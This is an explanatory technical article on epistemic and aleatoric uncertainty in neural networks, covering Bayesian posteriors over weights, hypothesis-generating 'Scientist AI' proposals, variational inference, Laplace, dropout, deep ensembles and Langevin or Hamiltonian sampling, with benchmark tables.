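# Epistemic uncertainty in neural networks: distributions over weights and distributions over hypotheses

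## What it means for a neural network to be uncertain

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which explanation of the data is right. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the right explanation, because outcomes vary by chance. The distinction matters for neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, because a network can learn just one of several explanations that fit its training data equally well and then give a false answer with near certainty. Researchers have tried to prevent this in two main ways. Some keep a probability distribution over the adjustable numbers inside the network. Others train a network to put a distribution over explicit explanations, such as diagrams of cause and effect, programs or statements in ordinary language.

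### Weights and maximum likelihood

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output by passing it through many connected units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Large networks have billions of weights. The number of units and the connections between them stay fixed, so the weights determine what the network computes. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last step is usually a softmax, a function that turns the final scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For a photograph, the output might be 0.97 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat".

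Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to the data, usually by the criterion of maximum likelihood. Write w for a complete setting of the weights and D for the training data, a list of inputs x with their correct outputs y. The likelihood of w is the probability that the network with those weights gives to all the correct outputs together. For independent examples it is a product:

P(D | w) = P(y₁ | x₁, w) × P(y₂ | x₂, w) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, w)

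Training searches for the w that makes this product as large as possible, and it produces a single value of w. In practice, the computer maximises the product's logarithm in many small steps. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which w is best.

The likelihood of a setting of the weights depends only on how well it fits the training examples. Two settings that give the same outputs on those examples have the same likelihood, however much they differ on other inputs, and a network with many weights usually has many such settings. Chance factors such as the random starting values determine which one training reaches. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of introductory lecture notes, that when the same network is trained several times on the same data, some of the resulting weights nearly match and others differ radically. Yoshua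 Bengio writes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that maximum likelihood tends to pick one explanation implicitly and ignore the other plausible ones, because nothing in the objective requires otherwise, and that when many explanations fit, the one picked is probably not the correct one.

The 0.97 for "dog" comes from that one setting of the weights. It doesn't show whether a thousand other settings that fit the data would also have given 0.97, or half of them would have given 0.1. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, therefore class the uncertainty of a single predictor as purely aleatoric, because it uses only one candidate, which gives only one distribution over outcomes. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) interprets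 the softmax output the same way, arguing that it presupposes exact knowledge of how inputs map to outputs.

The output can still depend on the amount of training data. Valdenegro-Toro describes a cat-and-dog classifier trained on only ten pictures, whose outputs lie close to 0.5 and move away from it as the training set grows. But someone who sees only an output of 0.5 cannot tell whether there were too few training pictures or the animal in the picture being classified is too blurred for anyone to identify.

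### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the standard survey, repeats the usual example of a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or her best estimate may be 20% but she is very unsure of that figure because she has little data. The 50% is roughly aleatoric uncertainty, and her doubt about the 20% is epistemic.

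Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different remedies. Someone who measures a table repeatedly with a ruler gets a slightly different reading each time, and taking more measurements doesn't make any single reading less noisy. A classifier that has seen a hundred dogs and one cat will fail on many cats, but more pictures of cats will improve it. Many researchers use this difference to define the terms, so that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data can reduce and aleatoric uncertainty is the rest. This definition has led to a dispute, which is easier to follow after seeing the mathematics.

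### Bayes' rule and the averaged prediction

Bayes' rule makes it possible to keep every candidate explanation in play. Let h stand for a candidate, which may be a setting of the weights or a theory in words. The prior P(h) is its probability before the data, and the posterior P(h | D) its probability afterwards:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(D | h) is again the likelihood, the probability of the data if h is right. P(D) is the sum of P(D | h) × P(h) over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. A candidate that fits the data well can still be improbable if it was improbable beforehand. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a medical test that is right 80% of the time, for an infection that one person in a thousand has. After a positive result, the probability of infection is only about 0.4%, because false alarms among the many healthy people far outnumber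 the true detections.

Researchers generally just assume a convenient prior distribution over weights. For explicit theories, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the theory's length in bits in some chosen language. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability. The choice of language affects the result, and how to choose the language is an open question.

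To predict, one averages over the candidates and gives each a weight equal to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, h) × P(h | D), with the sum running over all h

Because weights vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. Maximum likelihood amounts to putting the whole posterior on one candidate. The full average cannot be computed for any network of useful size, because the integral has one dimension per weight, and a list of all theories is no more manageable. Practical methods average a limited number of sampled candidates or train a network to approximate the average, and most of the subject's difficulties come from these approximations.

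### Two theories of harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which two theories fit the observations equally well and one of them predicts that an action will cause harm. Suppose, for example, that each theory has a posterior probability of 0.5, and that theory A gives harm a probability of 0.9 while theory B gives it 0.01. The posterior predictive probability of harm is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455.

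A network that had settled on theory B would give "no harm" a probability of 99%. If theory A is correct, harm follows nine times in ten, so the network's prediction would meet a 99% confidence threshold and still be wrong, and nothing in the training data would have revealed the mistake. Averaging the two theories gives harm a probability of 0.455, which is also inaccurate, but nobody would consider it low enough to go ahead.

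The average alone still does not say where the uncertainty comes from. For that, researchers use entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For an event of probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and it runs from 0 bits, when the outcome is certain, to 1 bit, when p is one half.

| | Probability of harm | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.90 | 0.469 |
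| Theory B | 0.01 | 0.081 |
| Mean of the two entropies | | 0.275 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.455 | 0.994 |
| Averaged prediction minus mean | | 0.719 |

The mean entropy, about 0.28 bits, is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew which theory was right. This is the aleatoric part. The other 0.72 bits exist only because the theories disagree. In general form, as Haas and Hüllermeier set it out:

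total entropy of the averaged prediction = mean entropy of the candidates' predictions + mutual information between candidate and outcome

Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Here it measures how much observing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and it is the field's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. If both theories had given harm a probability of 0.455, the averaged prediction and its total entropy would have been the same, but the mutual information would have been zero.

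A relevant observation reduces the disagreement. Suppose someone takes the action once and no harm follows. Theory A gave that outcome a probability of 0.1 and theory B gave it 0.99, so by Bayes' rule the probability of theory A falls from 50% to about 9%. The averaged probability of harm on a second, independent trial also falls to about 9%, and the mutual information falls from 0.72 to 0.33 bits.

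### The dispute over the two words

Defining epistemic uncertainty as what more training data would remove does not always agree with measuring it by mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction that has two kinds of input. The label of each kind 0 input is a fair coin flip. Every kind 1 input has the same label, a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data are of kind 0, and the task is to predict the label of a kind 1 input. The mutual information between the hidden bit and that label is one bit, however many kind 0 examples are added. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the measure, but none of it is by the definition, because more training data would not reduce it. A single kind 1 example would remove it, but the training data never include one.

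Young replaces the aleatoric–epistemic pair with three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source reduces. The boundary between the last two is gradual in practice. If one training input in a million were of kind 1, the uncertainty would fall, but only after roughly a million examples. Young also considers the objection that nobody takes the definition of epistemic uncertainty literally, and that people mean "reducible by some data or other". Young replies that working systems do apply it literally, for instance by collecting more data of the kind they already have when epistemic uncertainty is high.

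Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, raise a different objection, that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness of the process behind the training data, the randomness of the data in an evaluation, and the mean entropy of a model's own candidates, which are equal only in special cases. They also object to treating mutual information as a measurement of how far a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. It is the model's estimate of that fall, and in experiments with models simple enough for exact calculation, the estimate could be far off when there were few observations. The 0.72 bits in the example should be treated with the same caution, because the figure depends on the choice of the two theories and their equal weights.

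Their alternative starts from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. It defines uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic loss common in machine learning. How much of this uncertainty can be reduced depends on a stated plan for gathering data.

Others think the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is worth keeping. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, report that Sale and colleagues defend it as sound but always relative to a modelling set-up, because what counts as irreducible depends on whether one may add data, measure more features or use a richer class of models. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that a richer model can explain variation that had looked like noise. Alamri and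 colleagues showed this effect by training networks on a two-class problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. Networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. The excess looked aleatoric because more data did not reduce it, but wider networks removed it.

It seems safest to define epistemic uncertainty by its source, as uncertainty about which explanation is right, without specifying what would reduce it. Under this definition, Young's hidden bit is clearly epistemic, and so is uncertainty about which of several causal graphs (diagrams of which variable directly affects which) is right when they all predict the same observations. Bengio points out that even unlimited passive observation can fail to rule out all but one such graph. However it is defined, epistemic uncertainty still depends on which candidate explanations are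 considered. If every candidate makes the same mistake, the mutual information is zero even though the prediction is wrong.

### Weights or hypotheses

Bayes' rule does not specify what the candidates should be, and the two families of methods choose different ones. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They write that most past work combining deep learning with Bayesian methods tried to represent the posterior over a network's weights. They propose instead "a neural network (not a distribution over neural networks)" that generates explanatory hypotheses. This network has a single setting of its weights, and the variety of hypotheses it generates represents the uncertainty. Each run produces a causal model, and ideally the frequency of each model matches its posterior probability. Another network learns to turn the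 weighted hypotheses into answers.

Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to learn the appropriate uncertainty and so avoid confidently wrong predictions. They argue that maximum likelihood does not penalise a model for putting all its belief in one explanation, whereas their training objective pushes the generator to cover every plausible one. This is a strong argument against maximum likelihood but a much weaker one against distributions over weights, which also average over many candidates. An exact average of either kind would protect against an arbitrary choice among the candidates it includes. Whether averaging over hypotheses works better than averaging over weights when both averages are approximate still needs testing. Bengio and colleagues caution that researchers have so far tried the methods only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than the leading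 AI models to generate.

Bengio also notes that the plan could fail if the generator gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that deserves a good deal. Sampling from the generator will not reveal the error, because that hypothesis will hardly ever come up. He expects confidently wrong predictions to be rarer in that case than with a single hypothesis, but still to occur. In the example above, a generator that never produced theory A would put the probability of harm at 0.01, just as a network trained by maximum likelihood might.

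## How a distribution over weights is computed

When the candidates in Bayes' rule are settings of a network's weights w, the posterior is

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) × p(w) dw

The lower-case p denotes a probability density. For any one w, the numerator is easy to compute. One pass through the training data gives the likelihood, and the prior is usually a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for each weight. The denominator requires the same calculation for every possible w.

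### Why the integral is out of reach

Approximating p(D) with a grid of ten values per weight would take 1,000 runs through the data for a network with three weights, and 10^272,000 runs for ResNet-20, a small image classifier with about 272,000 weights. Drawing random networks from the prior works no better, because nearly all of them fit the data so badly that they add almost nothing to the integral, and the few that add much are too rare to be drawn.

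The posterior also has a complicated shape, with many peaks. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so a layer of 50 units gives every solution about 3 × 10^64 equivalent copies, each at its own peak. A method can safely miss these copies because they all make the same predictions. To represent epistemic uncertainty, however, it has to find the other peaks, where networks make the same predictions on the training data but different ones elsewhere.

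Because p(D) does not depend on w, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w). The ratio of the posterior at two settings of w doesn't involve p(D), and neither does the gradient of the log posterior, which is the direction in which it rises fastest. Every practical method relies on this. Some fit a simple distribution to the posterior, and others approximate it with a list of networks.

### Variational inference

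Variational inference starts with a family of simple distributions q(w) and adjusts the parameters of q until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log q(w) − log p(w | D), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Computing it directly would require p(D), but a rearrangement avoids this:

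log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO(q) = Σ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The ELBO is called the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed log p(D), the "evidence". The left side of the upper equation is constant, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the likelihood and the prior. Its sum term increases as the fit to the data improves. The KL term lowers the ELBO as q moves away from the prior, and without it q would shrink onto a single best-fitting network.

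The usual choice of q is a factorised Gaussian, also known as the mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own mean m and standard deviation σ and treats all weights as independent. In Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, each training step draws random noise ε, sets w = m + σε, and adjusts m and σ using the gradient. The prediction is the average of the network's outputs over several settings of w drawn from q. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, object that the factorised Gaussian doubles the number of parameters and still discards the correlations between weights.

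An example with two weights shows how losing the correlations can cause overconfidence. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data fix the sum w₁ + w₂ to within 0.1 but carry no information about the difference. The posterior is then a narrow diagonal ridge, along which a rise in one weight cancels a fall in the other, and the true standard deviation of each weight is about 0.71. A factorised Gaussian cannot represent this correlation, so the best one by the KL measure shrinks to fit inside the ridge, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for each weight. For a new input whose output is w₁ − w₂, the exact posterior gives a standard deviation of 1.41, while the approximation gives 0.14, which is ten times too small.

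The direction of the KL divergence adds to the problem because it heavily penalises a q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalises one that misses a plausible region. When the posterior has two well-separated peaks, a Gaussian q therefore tends to fit one and miss the other.

Toure and Stephens restore some of the correlations by writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, W = ABᵀ, and placing independent Gaussians on the entries of A and B. Weights that share a row of A or B then vary together. With thin matrices 15 columns wide, a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs 60,000 parameters instead of 2 million. Their models used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks, though the ensemble sometimes gave better probabilities on ordinary test data. The product form assumes that the rank of each weight matrix is no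 higher than the number of columns in A and B.

Until recently, variational training worked poorly on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, changed this with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It keeps the factorised Gaussian but finds it in a different way. At each step IVON

1. draws w from the current q and computes the gradient g of the average loss there;
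2. multiplies g by (w − m)/σ² to estimate the curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as each weight changes;
3. blends this noisy estimate into a running average h, with a correction that keeps h positive;
4. moves m against the averaged gradient, divided by the curvature;
5. sets σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where λ is normally the number of training examples and δ is a small constant that plays the part of the prior.

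If a small change to a weight would make the fit much worse, that weight gets a small σ. With 50,000 examples and h + δ = 0.5, for instance, σ is about 0.006.

Shen and colleagues report that IVON needs nearly the same computation as AdamW, a standard optimiser. Both took 0.38 hours to train ResNet-20. On the language model GPT-2, IVON took roughly a fifth longer, at 18.5 hours against 15.0 with 125 million weights and 44.7 against 37.5 with 355 million. For a GPT-2 with 773 million weights, perplexity on held-out text, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. Averaging over sampled weights lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight samples.

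### Laplace: curvature around one solution

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights ends near a peak ŵ of the posterior, and close to a peak the log posterior looks like an upside-down parabola:

log p(w | D) ≈ log p(ŵ | D) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at ŵ, and it measures how steeply the posterior falls away in each direction. Exponentiating the quadratic approximation to the log posterior gives an approximate posterior that is Gaussian, with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. This doesn't require retraining the network.

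The difficulty is the size of H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. For a network with 11.2 million weights, the size of the ResNet-18 image classifier, H would have about 125 trillion entries. Practical versions keep only the diagonal, approximate H layer by layer, or treat the weights in every layer except the last as certain. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of these methods, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) consider last-layer versions the most practical. These versions can often compute the averaged prediction from a formula in one pass through the network.

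Each shortcut leaves out some uncertainty. Keeping only the diagonal discards correlations between weights, as a factorised Gaussian does. A last-layer version treats the features computed by the earlier layers as fixed, so it ignores uncertainty about them. Even the full matrix describes only one peak, by extrapolating from the curvature at its top, ŵ. That curvature gives no information about any other peaks.

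### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting by switching off each hidden unit at random, with a fixed probability, at every training step. People normally turn it off before using the network. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, passing the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and treating the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Training takes the same compute as usual and there is only one network to store, but each prediction takes many passes instead of one.

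The method can be interpreted as variational inference with an unusual q, in which the weights leaving each unit are either all at their trained values or all zero. The dropout rate, which the user picks in advance, largely determines how wide the spread can be. Osband and colleagues noticed that duplicating the whole data set leaves the spread unchanged. They also found that in linear models, with the rate and the weight penalty held fixed, the spread doesn't shrink as the data set grows. A true posterior would narrow in both cases.

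### Two clusters and the gap between them

If a network's training inputs fall into two separate clusters, its uncertainty should be larger in the gap between them, where many curves fit the data. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that some of the methods above cannot produce this pattern in a network with one hidden layer.

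Take such a network with output

f(x) = Σ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)) + b, with ψ(a) = max(0, a)

where each aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input. In Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs alone, the weights inside aᵢ are fixed and only the output weights wᵢ are random. They are also independent, so their variances simply add:

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) × ψ(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

Each ψ(aᵢ(x))² is zero on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex, meaning a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex, so the variance anywhere between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 throughout the gap.

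For a factorised Gaussian, the weights inside aᵢ are random too, which adds a term that need not be convex. Foong and colleagues still proved a slightly weaker limit. If the line between two inputs passes through the origin, then at any point on it closer to the origin than both inputs, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same limit holds if the line crosses, at right angles, a plane on which one input variable is zero, and the point is closer to that plane than both inputs are. With variances of 0.01 at the clusters, the standard deviation can rise from 0.10 to at most 0.14 at such points between them. Researchers usually centre their data on the origin, so such lines are common.

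The proof uses only the form of q, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove the limit. The limit also applies to the Laplace approximation with a diagonal H. Correlated output weights could avoid it, because they add covariance terms that can be negative, which allows the variance to be higher in the middle than on either side.

Foong and colleagues then checked whether the exact posterior would widen in the gap. They used two clusters of points and a network with 50 hidden units. For reference, they carefully ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method described below, and computed the exact solution for an infinitely wide network. The two references agreed almost perfectly, and both were much more uncertain in the gap than near the data. The factorised Gaussian and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the clusters. This strongly suggests that the approximations cause the overconfidence,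 not the Bayesian network itself.

A second hidden layer removes the mathematical obstacle, because both approximations can then represent any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as one likes. In practice, maximising the ELBO did not find the right pattern. The standard deviations in the gap were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not fix this. Even when training started from a network that already had the right pattern, maximising the ELBO removed it. Shen and colleagues show one regression example in which IVON's uncertainty grows in such a gap, but one example is weak evidence that a better optimiser solves the problem.

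The flaw can lead to poor choices of training data. On a data set about ship propulsion with 14 input variables, Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points and then 50 times added the point with the highest predicted variance. With exact inference in the infinitely wide network, this gave a test error of 0.04, against 0.12 when they chose points at random. With a factorised Gaussian and one hidden layer, the error was 0.94, hardly better than always predicting the average, against 0.15 for random choice. The selection had missed whole clusters near the middle of the data. With four hidden layers, the two errors were about equal, at 0.31 and 0.32.

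### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, often five, trained from different random starts. Five networks need five times as much storage as one, and five times as much computation for training and prediction, although the work is easy to run in parallel. The networks usually end up on different peaks of the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the strong results of ensembles to this diversity and call ensembles the gold standard.

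An ensemble is a crude approximation to the posterior. Every member counts equally in the average, however probable its peak is. Each peak is represented by a single point, which leaves out the uncertainty around it. The random starts and the optimiser determine which peaks are found, and five networks can easily miss an important one.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods described so far by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both.

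| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training (SGD) | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

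Last-layer Laplace barely changes the likelihood of the single network. The ensemble has better accuracy and likelihood, though not better calibration, than every method that trains only one network. Combining five IVON runs, which adds a spread of weights around each peak, further improves accuracy and likelihood but worsens calibration. An earlier version of this combination won a 2021 NeurIPS competition that scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised processors.

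### Sampling with Hamiltonian and Langevin dynamics

Markov chain Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It produces a long chain of weight settings, each a random modification of the one before. The modifications follow rules which ensure that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest rule is to propose a small random change from w to w′ and accept it with probability p(w′ | D)/p(w | D), or always if this ratio is above one. The ratio can be computed without knowing p(D), which cancels. But with millions of weights, nearly every random change worsens the fit, so the chain hardly moves.

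Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes better proposals by using the gradient. Imagine w as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is

f(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

so that plausible networks lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its rolling for many small steps and proposes the place where it ends up. Momentum carries the ball a long way along a valley without taking it up the sides, so the proposal is both distant and plausible. An acceptance test then corrects for errors in the simulation. Each step needs a gradient over the entire training set, which is too expensive for most uses. Researchers mainly run the method to obtain a reference posterior, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that cheap approximations often differ substantially from it.

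Langevin dynamics replaces the occasional pushes with constant friction and noise. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, use the form

dw = v dt

dv = −∇f(w) dt − γv dt + √(2γ) dW

where v is the velocity, γ the friction and dW random noise. If the process ran for long enough in continuous time, the positions w would follow the posterior exactly. A computer has to take finite steps, and to save time it estimates each gradient from a small batch of the data. Both introduce bias. Paulin and colleagues go through the batches in a random order and then in reverse, so that many of the errors cancel. The bias is then proportional to the square of the step size, and halving the step cuts it to a quarter.

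Their proof assumes a landscape with a single smooth valley, which real networks do not have, so they sample only near solutions that ordinary training has found. They train a network for 15 passes over the data, then for five more while averaging its weights, which is called stochastic weight averaging (SWA). They then sample for 40 passes, with an added penalty for moving far from the averaged weights, and repeat the procedure from other random starts. At recognising clothing in photographs, hair colour in portraits and pneumonia in chest X-rays, the sampled networks were slightly more accurate and much better calibrated than ordinary ensembles of the same size. Four chains around the same solution converged to the same level of training loss, which is evidence that they had covered that neighbourhood but not that they had covered the posterior.

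*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sampler called pSMILE that relies on the randomness of the batches instead of adding its own noise. That randomness is stronger for some weights than for others, which biases the samples, so pSMILE rescales the gradients to even it out. It also undoes any step whose numerical error is unusually large. Without this safeguard, performance collapsed on large networks.

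Samplers avoid a fixed formula for the posterior, but chains short enough to run in a reasonable time stay close to their starting points. In practice, the method relies on those points already covering every region that matters.

### Has sampling become cheap?

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling is now practical and that the field should use it instead of variational and Laplace approximations. Their main claim is that, once a chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that produced that point, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. Training and sampling together would then take about twice as long as training alone. In the experiments by Paulin and colleagues, they took three times as long, with 20 passes of training followed by 40 of sampling.

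Sommer and Rügamer's own demonstration predicts the noise of aircraft wings with a network of fewer than 700 weights. A single chain of 1,000 samples gave better probabilities than variational inference, Laplace or an ensemble of ten. Matching it took an ensemble of 35 networks, which needed more computing time. For larger networks they collected results from other papers:

| Network and task | Weights | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
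|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log score ↑ | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 (pSMILE) |
| | | Accuracy ↑ | 0.90 (deep ensemble) | 0.91 (pSMILE) |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log score ↑ | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 (pSMILE) |
| | | Accuracy ↑ | 0.77 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 (pSMILE) |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood ↓ | 0.56 (SWA) | 0.31 (SMS-UBU) |
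| | | Calibration error ↓ | 0.014 (SWA) | 0.005 (SMS-UBU) |
| Llama 3 language model, fine-tuning | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text (AUROC) ↑ | 0.80 (SGD) | 0.95 (SGHMC) |
| | | Loss on English text ↓ | 4.20 (SGD) | 4.40 (SGHMC) |

Arrows show whether higher or lower is better. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability that the averaged prediction gives to the correct answer. SMS-UBU is the method of Paulin and colleagues, and SGHMC is a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that works with small batches. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar text receives a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one.

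Sampling does better than the baselines in most of these comparisons, but some of the baselines are weak. Only the ResNet-18 and vision transformer experiments compare sampling with a deep ensemble. SWA and SGD each produce a single network, so outperforming them does not show that sampling is better than other ways of averaging. On Llama 3, sampling increased the loss on English text.

The ResNet-18 ensemble also looks beatable. Its accuracy was 90% and its log score −0.30, while Shen and colleagues obtained 94% and the equivalent of −0.28 on the same data set from one ResNet-18 trained with ordinary SGD. The training recipes differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a better-trained ensemble might close the gap. In the original experiments, an older sampler, cyclical SGLD, scored very slightly better than pSMILE on both measures in that row, so the result supports sampling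 in general more than pSMILE in particular. Sommer and colleagues warn that a high log score does not prove that the samples represent the posterior faithfully.

The gains on the vision transformer are more convincing. The log score rises from −0.99 to −0.77, so the typical probability given to the correct class rises from 0.37 to 0.46, while accuracy stays about the same.

Sommer and Rügamer answer several objections:

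- *Nobody can tell whether a chain has converged.* They agree, and accept that sampling a large network is an approximation too. Their defence is that it is a more flexible one and often predicts better.
- *Variational and Laplace methods will always scale at least as well.* They grant that this may be true in some respects, but think better predictions are worth it if the costs are similar. They also want to use optimisation to find good starting points for many parallel chains.
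- *Some approximations have proven guarantees.* The proofs, they reply, rest on assumptions that usually fail for posteriors with many peaks.
- *Nobody could store many copies of a model like GPT-5.* Organisations able to train such a model could afford the storage, they argue, and everyone else can sample a small part of the weights or work with medium-sized networks.

The reply about convergence leaves a significant problem, because a method can predict better on average and still omit the one explanation that would have prevented a confidently wrong prediction. No standard diagnostic would reveal the omission. The proposed remedy is to run more chains from more starting points, and deep ensembles also work because they use many starting points.

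Each prediction requires a pass through every stored network. By their count, recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long per prediction as an ordinary network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They see this as the main practical obstacle and propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after training. For now, producing the samples is on par with ordinary training, but using them to make predictions is still slower.

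| Method | Networks stored | Passes per prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference with a factorised Gaussian, including IVON | Two numbers per weight, equivalent to two networks | One per sample (64 in the IVON image tests) | Ignores correlations between weights and usually covers one peak |
| Laplace | One, plus curvature | One with a formula, otherwise one per sample | Describes one peak from the curvature at its top |
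| Monte Carlo dropout | One | One per random set of missing units | The dropout rate, chosen in advance, largely sets the spread |
| Deep ensemble | One per member, often five | One per member | Has no spread around each solution and may miss peaks |
| Hamiltonian or Langevin sampling | One per retained sample, up to thousands | One per retained sample | Chains stay near their starting points, and predictions are expensive |

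## What weight distributions predict away from the training data

Foong and colleagues found that the exact posterior of a small network was properly uncertain between two clusters of data, while approximations that required little computation were not. But a more exact posterior does not always help with unfamiliar inputs. In 2021, a group with very large computing resources computed a near-exact posterior for image classifiers. It performed better than every less computationally demanding method on familiar images, but worse than nearly all of them on distorted ones.

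### A reference posterior for image classifiers

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their main network was a ResNet-20, trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 simulation steps, or about an hour. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. The run used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, compared with 500 for a conventionally trained network. They used the result as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

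Comparing the chains gives some evidence of whether they converged. If each chain covers the same range of predictions, pooling them should add little variance. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and 98% on a set of film reviews, the standard diagnostic showed almost no difference between chains, although some weights still differed greatly. One long chain produced nearly the same variety of predictions as several, which suggests that long chains depend less on their starting points than the short ones in practical samplers.

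The group then tested all methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and fog, to the test images at five strengths. "Agreement" is the share of distorted images on which a method picks the same class as the reference.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, distorted images | Agreement, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (reference) | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% (one chain against the other two) |
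| One network, ordinary training (SGD) | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Factorised Gaussian | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Langevin sampling (SGLD) | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
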